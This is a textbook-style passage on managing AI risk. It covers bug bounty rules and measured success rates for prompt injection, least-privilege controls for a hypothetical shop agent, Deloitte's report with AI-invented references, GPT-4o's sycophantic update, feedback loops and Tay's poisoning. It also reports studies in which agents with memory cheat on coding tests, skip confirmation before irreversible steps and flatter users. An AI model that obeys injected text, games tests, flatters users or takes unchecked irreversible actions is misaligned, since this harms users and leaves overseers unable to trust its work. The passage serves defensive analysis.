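A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, so its rules have to specify which flaws count. Google started a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues among the exclusions. Yet Google pays up to $15,000 for leaks of a victim's sensitive data and up to $20,000 for changes to a victim's account, and prompt injection is an obvious way to cause either. The exclusion makes more sense if it covers only injections that change what the model writes, because taken literally it would also rule out EchoLeak.

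Google directs reports of content problems to the feedback buttons in its products, which can collect details such as the model and the context. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of an earlier programme: they usually affect only the user's own session, duplicates are hard to identify, which matters when only the first person to report a bug gets paid, and there may be infinitely many of them. The last two reasons apply equally to prompt injection, so the difference must be that prompt injection has a victim.

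Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a useful feature and need protections around it. Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into either category. Microsoft could fix the loophole in EchoLeak, but people want an assistant because it follows written instructions. Google now partly avoids having to choose between the categories, because a single panel reviews each report and pays the highest reward available under either one.

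OpenAI uses different criteria. Under a policy published in November 2025, OpenAI (2025) assigns vulnerability numbers to flaws that could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. The policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. It also generally excludes flaws on OpenAI's own servers, whatever their effect. EchoLeak affected Copilot, which runs on Microsoft's servers, so a similar flaw on OpenAI's servers would probably not get a number. A vulnerability number is therefore good evidence that a vendor regards something as a security flaw, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

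In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty alongside its security bounty. The safety bounty covers third-party prompt injection that hijacks a victim's agent to leak data or do something harmful. Access beyond a user's authorised permissions goes to the security bounty, public jailbreak reports remain out of scope, and staff can move reports between the two programmes. A report of an attack like EchoLeak, which Microsoft treated as a critical security vulnerability, would therefore go first to OpenAI's safety bounty.

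OpenAI gave its reasons for the separation in earlier rules for its security bounty, where it wrote that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. David C makes the same point about prompt injection. So a company should handle issues that engineers can't directly fix outside its process for fixing individual bugs.

The safety bounty also requires an attack to work at least half the time. That rule is sensible for checking reports, since staff have to reproduce what they pay for, but it would be a bad way to judge risk. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time and each try is independent, an attacker who sends it to 100 people has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

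Microsoft rates prompt injection critical if it can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf without any click, and important if the user has to do something first. It doesn't count getting the model to reveal its standing instructions as a vulnerability. It lists content issues, including unfair treatment of demographic groups, separately and gives them no severity ratings.

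Microsoft's rules for a Copilot hacking event in early 2026 follow the same logic. They excluded injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker, and asked people to report inaccurate or offensive content as "AI derived harm". Standard awards went up to $30,000 for code injection but only $8,000 for "inference manipulation", which includes prompt injection, even for critical flaws.

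Here is how the three companies would probably handle some typical reports:

| Report | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant leak a user's files | AI bounty | Safety bounty | Critical vulnerability |
| A user persuades the model to be offensive | Product feedback | No public bounty | Content issue, no severity rating |
| The model invents a fact unprompted | Product feedback | Model feedback, no vulnerability number | "AI derived harm", no bounty |

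The companies disagree about the name of the programme but agree that a hijacked assistant is serious when it harms somebody other than the attacker. The shop could adopt that test, but like any company that deploys an agent, it has to count itself among the possible victims. Suppose a customer hides a line in an email that makes the agent refund his own £200 order. Vendors wrote their rules to protect the users of their products, so a rule based on harm to other users might dismiss this case because no other customer is affected, even though the shop loses £200.

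### How often attacks succeed

The success rate of prompt injection varies widely with the task the model is doing. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Both sets of results are for the same model, so a buyer can't judge resistance to prompt injection from the model's name.

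An attack's success rate also depends on how it reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Another AI model, trained to attack, wrote malicious messages and sent them directly through the chat, and about 0.05 per cent succeeded. When the instructions were hidden in content that an agent processed, the average success rate was 3.77 per cent, about 75 times as high. The higher figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' email.

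In a competition that Gray Swan ran with the British and American government AI institutes and several AI developers, people had to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 per cent of attempts. No model withstood every attack, and success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker who has practised on one company's agent may be able to reuse the same methods on another's.

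*ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), from the AI-safety company Alice, is less comforting. It tested eight models as office agents in 147 hostile scenarios from seven industries, and every frontier model failed in most of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the competition, whose rate per attempt includes clumsy attacks. The benchmark's rate per scenario depends on how good the prepared attacks are. Alice has a commercial reason to publish alarming numbers, but a risk owner facing a skilled attacker should probably give the scenario rate more weight.

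Developers also differ in what they publish about prompt injection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents. Anthropic had tested injection in four settings, including 129 browser environments, and showed for some settings how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks on connected applications, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. A buyer could not have ranked the three models on that evidence.

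### What repeated attempts do

The formula for repeated runs in the discussion of unsafe actions, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assumes that attempts are independent, but a comparison with measured rates shows that attacks on the same target are not. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from the computer-use test without safeguards. Because the tests differ, the rows don't show which model is safer.

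| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The formula is nearly right over ten attempts, but over 100 it greatly overestimates how often attacks succeed, probably because the tasks left after the easy ones have been hijacked are much harder to hijack. Repeated attempts against a single well-protected task therefore bring diminishing returns. But 63 per cent is still a very high failure rate for a security measure, and an attacker who fails at one company can try the next with almost no extra effort.

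A long run of failed attacks is encouraging but limited evidence. Willison (2026) commented in June on a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He accepted that developers' training against injection appears to make attacks much harder, but saw no guarantee that it would stop a more sophisticated attacker. After *n* independent failures and no successes, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, which here is 0.05 per cent. That bound holds only if future attackers resemble the ones in the test, so it doesn't apply to a criminal with a new technique.

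### Limiting what a successful attack can reach

A rough formula shows where a risk owner has the most influence:

expected loss = *N* × *p* × *L*

*N* is the number of attacks, *p* the share that succeed and *L* the loss from each success. Suppose the shop's agent receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, 3.77 per cent of them succeed, and each success leaks fifty customers' addresses. The shop should expect about 38 successful attacks and 1,900 leaked addresses a year. A model with an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent would reduce the leak to 250 addresses. But the attacker controls *N* and could send 10,000 emails instead. The supplier largely controls *p*, and the shop controls *L*.

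David C therefore puts the most emphasis on fixed-rule safeguards outside the model. He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a principle from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. An agent reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the company would let the stranger do.

This principle shows a gap in the shop's earlier control, which allows outgoing mail only to the address on the order. An attacker who buys a £5 plug can put his own address on the order, and the agent could then send him the fifty addresses without breaking the rule. The shop should also allow the agent to open only a customer's own orders while it handles that customer's email. Then a successful injection gets the attacker only his own data.

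Marking outside text as data and training models to resist injection are still worthwhile, because they reduce *p*. David C advises distrusting any product whose seller claims it will "stop" prompt injection. He also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool requests. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, so a series of refused requests for other customers' records may be the first sign of one.

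Refunds are harder, because no customer has the authority to grant himself one. Under a strict reading of the principle, the agent would lose its refund function whenever it read an email, and it reads emails all day. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model, and Willison still advises against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. The shop could still let the agent propose refunds and have an ordinary program pay only those that match a recorded return, to the card that paid for the order. A member of staff would handle goodwill refunds, because no fixed rule can check them.

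## Model error and the government report with invented references

In July 2025, an Australian government department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte that cited books that don't exist. Nobody had attacked the AI tools behind the false references, and the tools only produced text, so this is a fairly pure case of model error, although people had several chances to catch the mistakes before publication.

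### What Deloitte delivered

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, and the final report ran to 237 pages.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, came across a reference to a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of it. As Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, recounts, he concluded that it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". A journalist then sent the department a list of errors, which appears in letters and emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025):

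- Two books by Crawford did not exist. The report cited one of them on five different pages.
- A 2012 law-journal article by Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist.
- An article by Terry Carney was real but had the wrong title. The report used it to support a point about modular software design, whereas Carney had argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

Tadros and Karp (2025) noted in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the report also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

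Deloitte explained the cause in a letter dated 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The employment department had agreed to one use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code, after Deloitte submitted a proposal that covered the tool's risks. Near the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations from a list of sources and a style guide. The false references came from the AI tools used for this seemingly routine publishing work.

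The employment department replied that Deloitte had apologised at once for the errors but had never said that AI had caused them. The department asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the contract's value, and Deloitte did. Senator Barbara Pocock thought Deloitte should have refunded the full amount.

The corrected report, published in early October, removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes and disclosed the use of AI. Deloitte's covering letter describes this disclosure as a record of the agreed code-analysis tool and lists no disclosure of the two publishing tasks, so a reader could easily conclude that the approved tool had invented the books.

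Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true, since the findings came largely from examining the system itself. But the department had paid for independent assurance, and a reader who finds one invented book in the report has good reason to check everything else in it.

### The error and the missed check

Deloitte gave two accounts of how it checked the report. In September, it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some but not all of the errors. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The remedy depends on which account is more accurate. If staff reviewed the output but missed errors, they need a better method, such as looking up every title in a library catalogue. If they skipped the review, someone needs the power to hold back a report until the review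 is done.

A company could record this in its risk register as "staff fail to check AI output". The obvious treatment would be training, but Deloitte's whole team had already been trained, including on the importance of checking outputs against sources. If the company instead recorded the risk as "the model invents references", it would be led to the more useful question of whether a model should complete citations at all.

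The model's error is therefore the hazard to register. The review is a control and belongs in the same entry, with an estimate of how many errors it catches. Skipping the review does no harm by itself, because an accurate report stays accurate when nobody reviews it.

### Integrity as accuracy and completeness

Deloitte's problem was arguably already an information-security risk. ISO/IEC's final draft of the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 27000 defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, as the textbook does. IsecT's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026) reports the same number of definitions in the published standard as in the draft, so this one probably survived. A reference list with invented books is inaccurate, and the definition does not require an attacker or an unauthorised change.

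The draft also warns that an organisation can suffer if information "lacks or loses integrity". Information that "lacks" integrity could well include a footnote that was already false when the model wrote it.

However, an ISO/IEC 27001 assessment looks for ways that information could *lose* integrity, and a footnote that was false from the start has not lost any. Electropedia's definition of data *integrity* (2019) requires only that nobody has altered or destroyed the data in an unauthorised and undetected way, so the invented books in Deloitte's report would meet it. The American and textbook definitions differ too, so the wording alone is unlikely to settle the question.

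### What security controls can detect

It is more informative to look at how the usual controls work. One common integrity control is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single letter almost certainly changes the code, so the program can test whether

hash(file today) = hash(file when approved)

If Deloitte had hashed its report on 4 July, the file would have passed a hash check every day until the correction, even though it cited books that don't exist, because the check only compares a document with an earlier version of itself. Access controls would have shown an authorised consultant at work, and a backup would have preserved the invented footnotes. Somebody has to look outside the company's files to find out whether a cited book exists.

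This reply goes too far when the company already has the correct version. Deloitte gave its model a list of sources. If that list was accurate, a simple program could have compared the finished footnotes with it and flagged every title that wasn't there. Carney's article may be an example, since its real title seems to have turned into a false one during processing. Such a change is close to an improper modification, even on the narrower definitions.

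Attackers can also exploit a model's errors. Models that write code sometimes name software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for a developer to install it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.63 and 5.02 per cent of the packages they named were invented. The best model in a 2024 study had a rate of 3.59 per cent, so the problem isn't disappearing by itself. A security team can limit the damage by letting developers install only packages on an approved list.

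Model error should therefore go in the AI register by default. It also needs a security entry if the output can be compared with a trusted record or if an attacker could exploit the mistake. A company that filed it only under integrity would probably end up with controls that protect false statements from alteration.

### What missed errors cost

The formula for expected losses from prompt injection also works for model error, with one more term for review:

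expected cost = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*

*N* is now the number of outputs, *e* the share that contain an error, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *L* the average cost of an error they miss. Suppose the invented shop's agent writes 100,000 replies a year and 2 per cent contain an error. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, and each one they miss costs £12 in refunds and extra work. The agent then makes 2,000 errors a year, of which 800 reach customers and cost the shop £9,600.

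| Situation | Errors made | Errors missed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 2,000 | 800 | £9,600 |
| New model with half the error rate | 1,000 | 400 | £4,800 |
| Same model, reviewers catch 80% | 2,000 | 400 | £4,800 |
| New model, but reviewers relax and catch 20% | 1,000 | 800 | £9,600 |

The last row is easy to overlook. Reviewers who rarely find a mistake may start reading less carefully, and the shop could then pay for a better model without any benefit to its customers.

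The shop can measure *e* by checking a random sample of replies against its manuals. It can estimate *c* by planting 50 wrong replies in the review queue and counting how many the staff flag. If they flag 30, the estimate is 60 per cent, but with a sample this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. Both measurements need repeating after each retraining, since a changed system can make new errors.

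An average cost per error works for wrong delivery dates but not for dangerous heater advice. Two cases of dangerous advice among the 800 errors would add only £24 to the total, so the shop should estimate errors on safety questions separately.

The harm does not always grow with the number of errors. For Deloitte, one implausible title was enough to start the scrutiny that led to the refund. The chance that such a report contains at least one missed error is therefore a more useful figure than the number of errors. If a model gets 1 per cent of a report's 200 references wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those errors, each reference has a 0.2 per cent chance of being wrong in the final version. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the report is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent.

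### Error rates in current models

The best current models are very accurate on simple questions, but less consistent than their single-try scores would imply. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent.

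Individual people working without tools answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly. This doesn't show whether the models are better or worse than people, because the researchers had removed questions that many people failed and kept ones that models failed. For the same reason, the shop can't simply use 2 or 4 per cent as its own error rate.

About half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong every time, so running the model twice and comparing the answers would not reveal those errors. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 per cent on that measure at high reasoning effort and 63.1 per cent at low effort, so a company that lowers the setting to save money should expect more mistakes. Article 15 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate those systems are, but a buyer still has to ask which settings the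 figure applies to.

Error rates are much higher when a model has to supply references from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. The five models released in 2026 invented a reference in 35.3 per cent of their responses and got every detail right in only 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o, one of the two models behind Deloitte's in-house tool, gave a real paper with a working identifier 47.1 per cent of the time. The tested models had no web search, which would probably have helped, whereas Deloitte's model had a source list to work from. Claude Opus 4.8 invented the fewest references, 10.2 per cent, partly because it declined to answer about half the time, which takes some of the user's time but is at least visible to them.

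Reviewers often miss these errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that 78.8 per cent of nonexistent citations got past the moderators of arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication. Those moderators don't set out to check references. But when the researchers followed biology papers from another such site into journals, 85.3 per cent of the invented citations survived editing and peer review. If the shop's reviewers also caught only about 15 per cent of errors, its yearly loss would be £20,400 instead of £9,600. Zhao and colleagues think such errors are probably more common in government reports, and harder to detect, because policy documents have no equivalent of a citation index for checking factual claims.

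### Waymo, and what would replace the model

An error rate can't show whether a company should use a model unless somebody compares it with the alternative's. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars of Alphabet's Waymo from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that another car had tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. The DMV said that the cars' entering construction zones was an imminent hazard to public safety, and Waymo paused its freeway rides in every state.

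Yet Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported that month, found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. Waymo has an obvious interest in this figure, but if it is even roughly right, replacing all its cars with human drivers would injure more people.

The average is much weaker evidence about freeways. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, so most of those miles were probably on ordinary streets. A car can be safer than a person overall and still be worse at recognising a closed lane. Its mistakes are also more likely to recur than a person's, because every car in the fleet runs much the same software. The DMV's order therefore seems reasonable, since it keeps the cars away from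 a situation they have repeatedly handled badly and lets them continue on city streets, where they compare well with human drivers.

People also get references wrong. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites an early manual check that found errors in 25.4 per cent of quotations, with major errors in 11.9 per cent. Most of these errors were misreadings of real sources rather than invented references, but a consultancy that assumed its staff made no errors would still be comparing its model with the wrong baseline.

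Deloitte could also have formatted its citations with a reference manager, which stores the details of each source and applies a style guide by fixed rules. It will copy a mistake typed into it, but it doesn't invent books, so even a model with a very low error rate would have been hard to justify for that job.

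## Drift from a learning loop and the ChatGPT update that flattered users

A model can pass its tests before release and then change because of how people use it. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. No attacker caused the problem, and OpenAI's own staff had approved the release.

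### How ratings changed GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. During reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

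OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial separately, so the ratings alone may not have been enough to cause the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as pursuing human approval instead of better answers, especially through flattery or agreement. The updated model also fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Both accounts came soon after the event, and OpenAI called the longer one an early assessment.

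A new signal can weaken an old one even if nobody reduces the old one's weight. Suppose training scores each reply like this:

score = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + *w* × user reaction

An honest reply gets 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for user reaction. A flattering reply gets 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. When *w*, the weight on user reaction, is zero, the honest reply scores higher, 0.83 to 0.73. When *w* is 0.3, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.94 to 0.89, even though the weights on helpfulness and safety are unchanged.

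The scores are invented, but the weights come from an experiment at Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart, and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each reward was applied to its own set of prompts, so a plain sum is a simplification. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 per cent. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and heavy optimisation could teach the model to close with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users also tend not to reward refusals, so the heart predictor sometimes marked down correct ones. The invented shop's agent has the same problem whenever it correctly refuses a refund.

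### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. But the company judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could hardly reveal that training on ratings had gone wrong.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, which is close to how a security team thinks about risk. The users in this case were ordinary people who liked being agreed with. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good figures and launched the update.

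The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. The rule about testers' judgement is probably the most useful, because it also covers problems that nobody has written a test for.

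### Four kinds of change that people call drift

In a learning loop, a system's outputs influence what it later learns from. People use "drift" for at least four kinds of change, and not all of them involve a learning loop.

| What changes | Example in the shop | Is there a loop? |
|---|---|---|
| The world, while the model stays fixed | The returns policy changes and the agent quotes the old one | Not necessarily |
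| The model, continuously, as people use it | Every rating adjusts the agent at once | Yes |
| The model, when a developer retrains it on a batch of feedback | Monthly retraining rewards refunds | Yes, with one turn per retraining |
| The agent's stored memory, while the model stays fixed | The agent notes that refunds end complaints | Yes, if the notes come from its own work |

The GPT-4o update came from batch retraining, and OpenAI stopped the loop after one bad round. If the April version had stayed in use, users' ratings of its flattery could have gone into the next round of training.

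When an agent's inputs change, it is easy to think the agent itself has changed. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent with memory on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, covering the period when it was approaching collapse. Unsafe replies increased as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive, but they also increased for an agent without memory. Someone who tested only the agent with memory could have blamed its memory for an increase caused by the emails.

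### Two identical districts and one patrol

A loop can go wrong even if all its data is true. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have exactly one incident a day. Police records start with 11 incidents in North and 10 in South. Every morning, the only patrol goes to the district with the higher count, finds that day's incident and records it. After 30 days, the records show 41 incidents in North and 10 in South. North's share of recorded incidents has risen from 52 to 80 per cent, although incidents are equally frequent in both districts.

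An auditor could check all 51 records and find no mistake, even though 30 incidents in South are missing because the patrol never went there.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a less rigid version. In their model, an urn holds one coloured ball for each recorded incident. The police draw a ball to choose a district, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find an incident. When they do add a ball, the chance that it belongs to district A is

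*n*ₐ*λ*ₐ / (*n*ₐ*λ*ₐ + *n*ᵦ*λ*ᵦ)

where *n* is the number of balls for each district and *λ* the chance of finding an incident on a visit. If the two chances are equal, they cancel out, and the new ball only reflects the existing shares. The records therefore never reveal that the districts are alike. Starting from 11 and 10, North's long-run share is a matter of luck and will usually end up somewhere between about 30 and 75 per cent.

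If the chances differ at all, the district with the higher chance eventually gets all the patrols. With chances of 10 and 11 per cent, it should get only about 52 per cent of them. Ensign and colleagues found the same pattern using estimated drug incidents in Oakland, California, for the two districts with the most records. The busier district should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but the model moved towards sending it 100 per cent.

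Residents' crime reports don't depend on where the patrol went, so including them reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If patrols go to a district 90 per cent of the time, the system should discard 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there. With this change, their simulations moved towards the right shares. But the correction works only if patrols sometimes visit both districts. In the North and South example, where the patrol always goes north, it would discard every record and leave the patrol there, so somebody would first have to send the patrol south occasionally.

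The choice of algorithm also matters. *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), describes a simulation of two districts with equal crime, one of which started with 80 per cent of the patrols. A rule that sent patrols in proportion to recorded crime kept the split at 80 to 20. A simple machine-learning model sent every patrol to the district that started with more after about 40 weeks. When the agency ran the same model ten times from an even split, each district ended up with all the patrols in five runs.

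Older methods can have the same problem, and the bias does not always run the same way. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore. It compared PredPol, a commercial prediction method, with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers where past crime was densest. Both developed feedback loops. PredPol was less biased on average but became biased faster, and in some settings the extra patrols went to mostly White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies. These results are good evidence of how the methods tend to behave, but weaker evidence of what happened on actual streets, because they come from a simulation with assumed rates of detection and reporting.

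### Tay and deliberate poisoning

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter and other networks. Tay was supposed to learn more about language the more people talked to it (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Within 24 hours it was posting offensive messages. PCWorld reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

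If that is right, Tay was largely a security failure. People deliberately fed it bad material through a channel Microsoft had left open, which is data poisoning. Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people suspected that users had asked Tay to "repeat after me" and that it learned the phrases as well as repeating them. If Tay only repeated them, the episode was not drift, because it hadn't learned anything.

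Drift can happen without an attack. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes "unintended long-term state poisoning", in which an agent turns a passing request into a permanent habit and so weakens its own security. Some security researchers nevertheless treat all drift as a security problem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists gradual drift as a threat, whether the agent's experience is hostile or merely unrepresentative, and notes that no single step looks abnormal.

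A risk owner can ask whether the problem would remain if every user were honest. GPT-4o's flattery would have remained, since it only took people pressing the button for answers they liked. The shop's drift towards refunds would remain too. If a group of customers agreed to give five stars to every refund and one star to every refusal, the shop would also face a poisoning attack and need security controls, such as a limit on ratings per customer. Those controls wouldn't stop honest ratings from causing drift, so the entry for drift should stay in the AI register, and the ratings channel should have its own security entry.

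### Agents that change through memory or self-training

Researchers have recently observed drift under controlled conditions, including in a case very like the shop's. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that stored its past cases and customers' feedback, and they gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Ten queries give only a rough measure of behaviour, but the logs support the explanation.

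In the same study, models retrained themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks they had set, and their safety scores fell more gradually, drifting down throughout. A gradual decline gives a company several chances to notice, whereas one customer can change an agent with memory between two tests.

Memories of harmless work can also make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect experience from benign tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. All seven became more likely to comply, although the models had not changed. Replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length left compliance close to the original rates, so longer prompts were not the cause. Nearly all the memories were about how to complete tasks, and few were about when to stop. Safety did not recover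 in tests run every 20 steps. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents then refused harmless requests as well.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to stop seeking confirmation during small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the agent wrote itself a note. With that note in memory, agents took irreversible steps in simulated high-stakes tasks without making the checks that would have revealed a problem. In another experiment, agents made legitimate repairs to outdated software tests, then received coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so the agents could pass only by cheating.

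| Study | Model | What the researchers measured | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Harmful browser tasks attempted successfully | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful browser tasks attempted successfully | 17% | 23% |
| Liang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Unsafe actions in high-stakes coding tasks that called for confirmation | Under 1% | 49% |
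| Liang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Cheating on coding tasks | 29% | 74% |
| Liang and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | Cheating on coding tasks | 18% | 19% |

Fable 5 hardly changed in the cheating test, which is encouraging, but it changed considerably elsewhere. With memory of conversations in which users complained that earlier feedback had been too soft, it found flaws in 54 per cent of sound arguments, compared with at most 4 per cent without memory. Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect on models. Claude Sonnet 5 then preferred the user's weaker poem in 84 per cent of pairs, up from 52.5 per cent. This looks a lot like GPT-4o's sycophancy, but it happened without any retraining.

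These rates don't predict what will happen in ordinary use, because Liang and colleagues designed their scenarios to bring out harmful effects and mostly tested one family of models. But the direction of the effect is hard to dismiss, since separate teams found the same direction with different models, tasks and kinds of memory.

Reading the agent's notes is a weak safeguard. In the confirmation experiment, 93 per cent of the notes were broader than what the user had asked for, but a note's breadth did not reliably predict unsafe behaviour. Some agents also overgeneralised from an exact transcript, which contains no bad note for a reviewer to find. Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules. This raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4.

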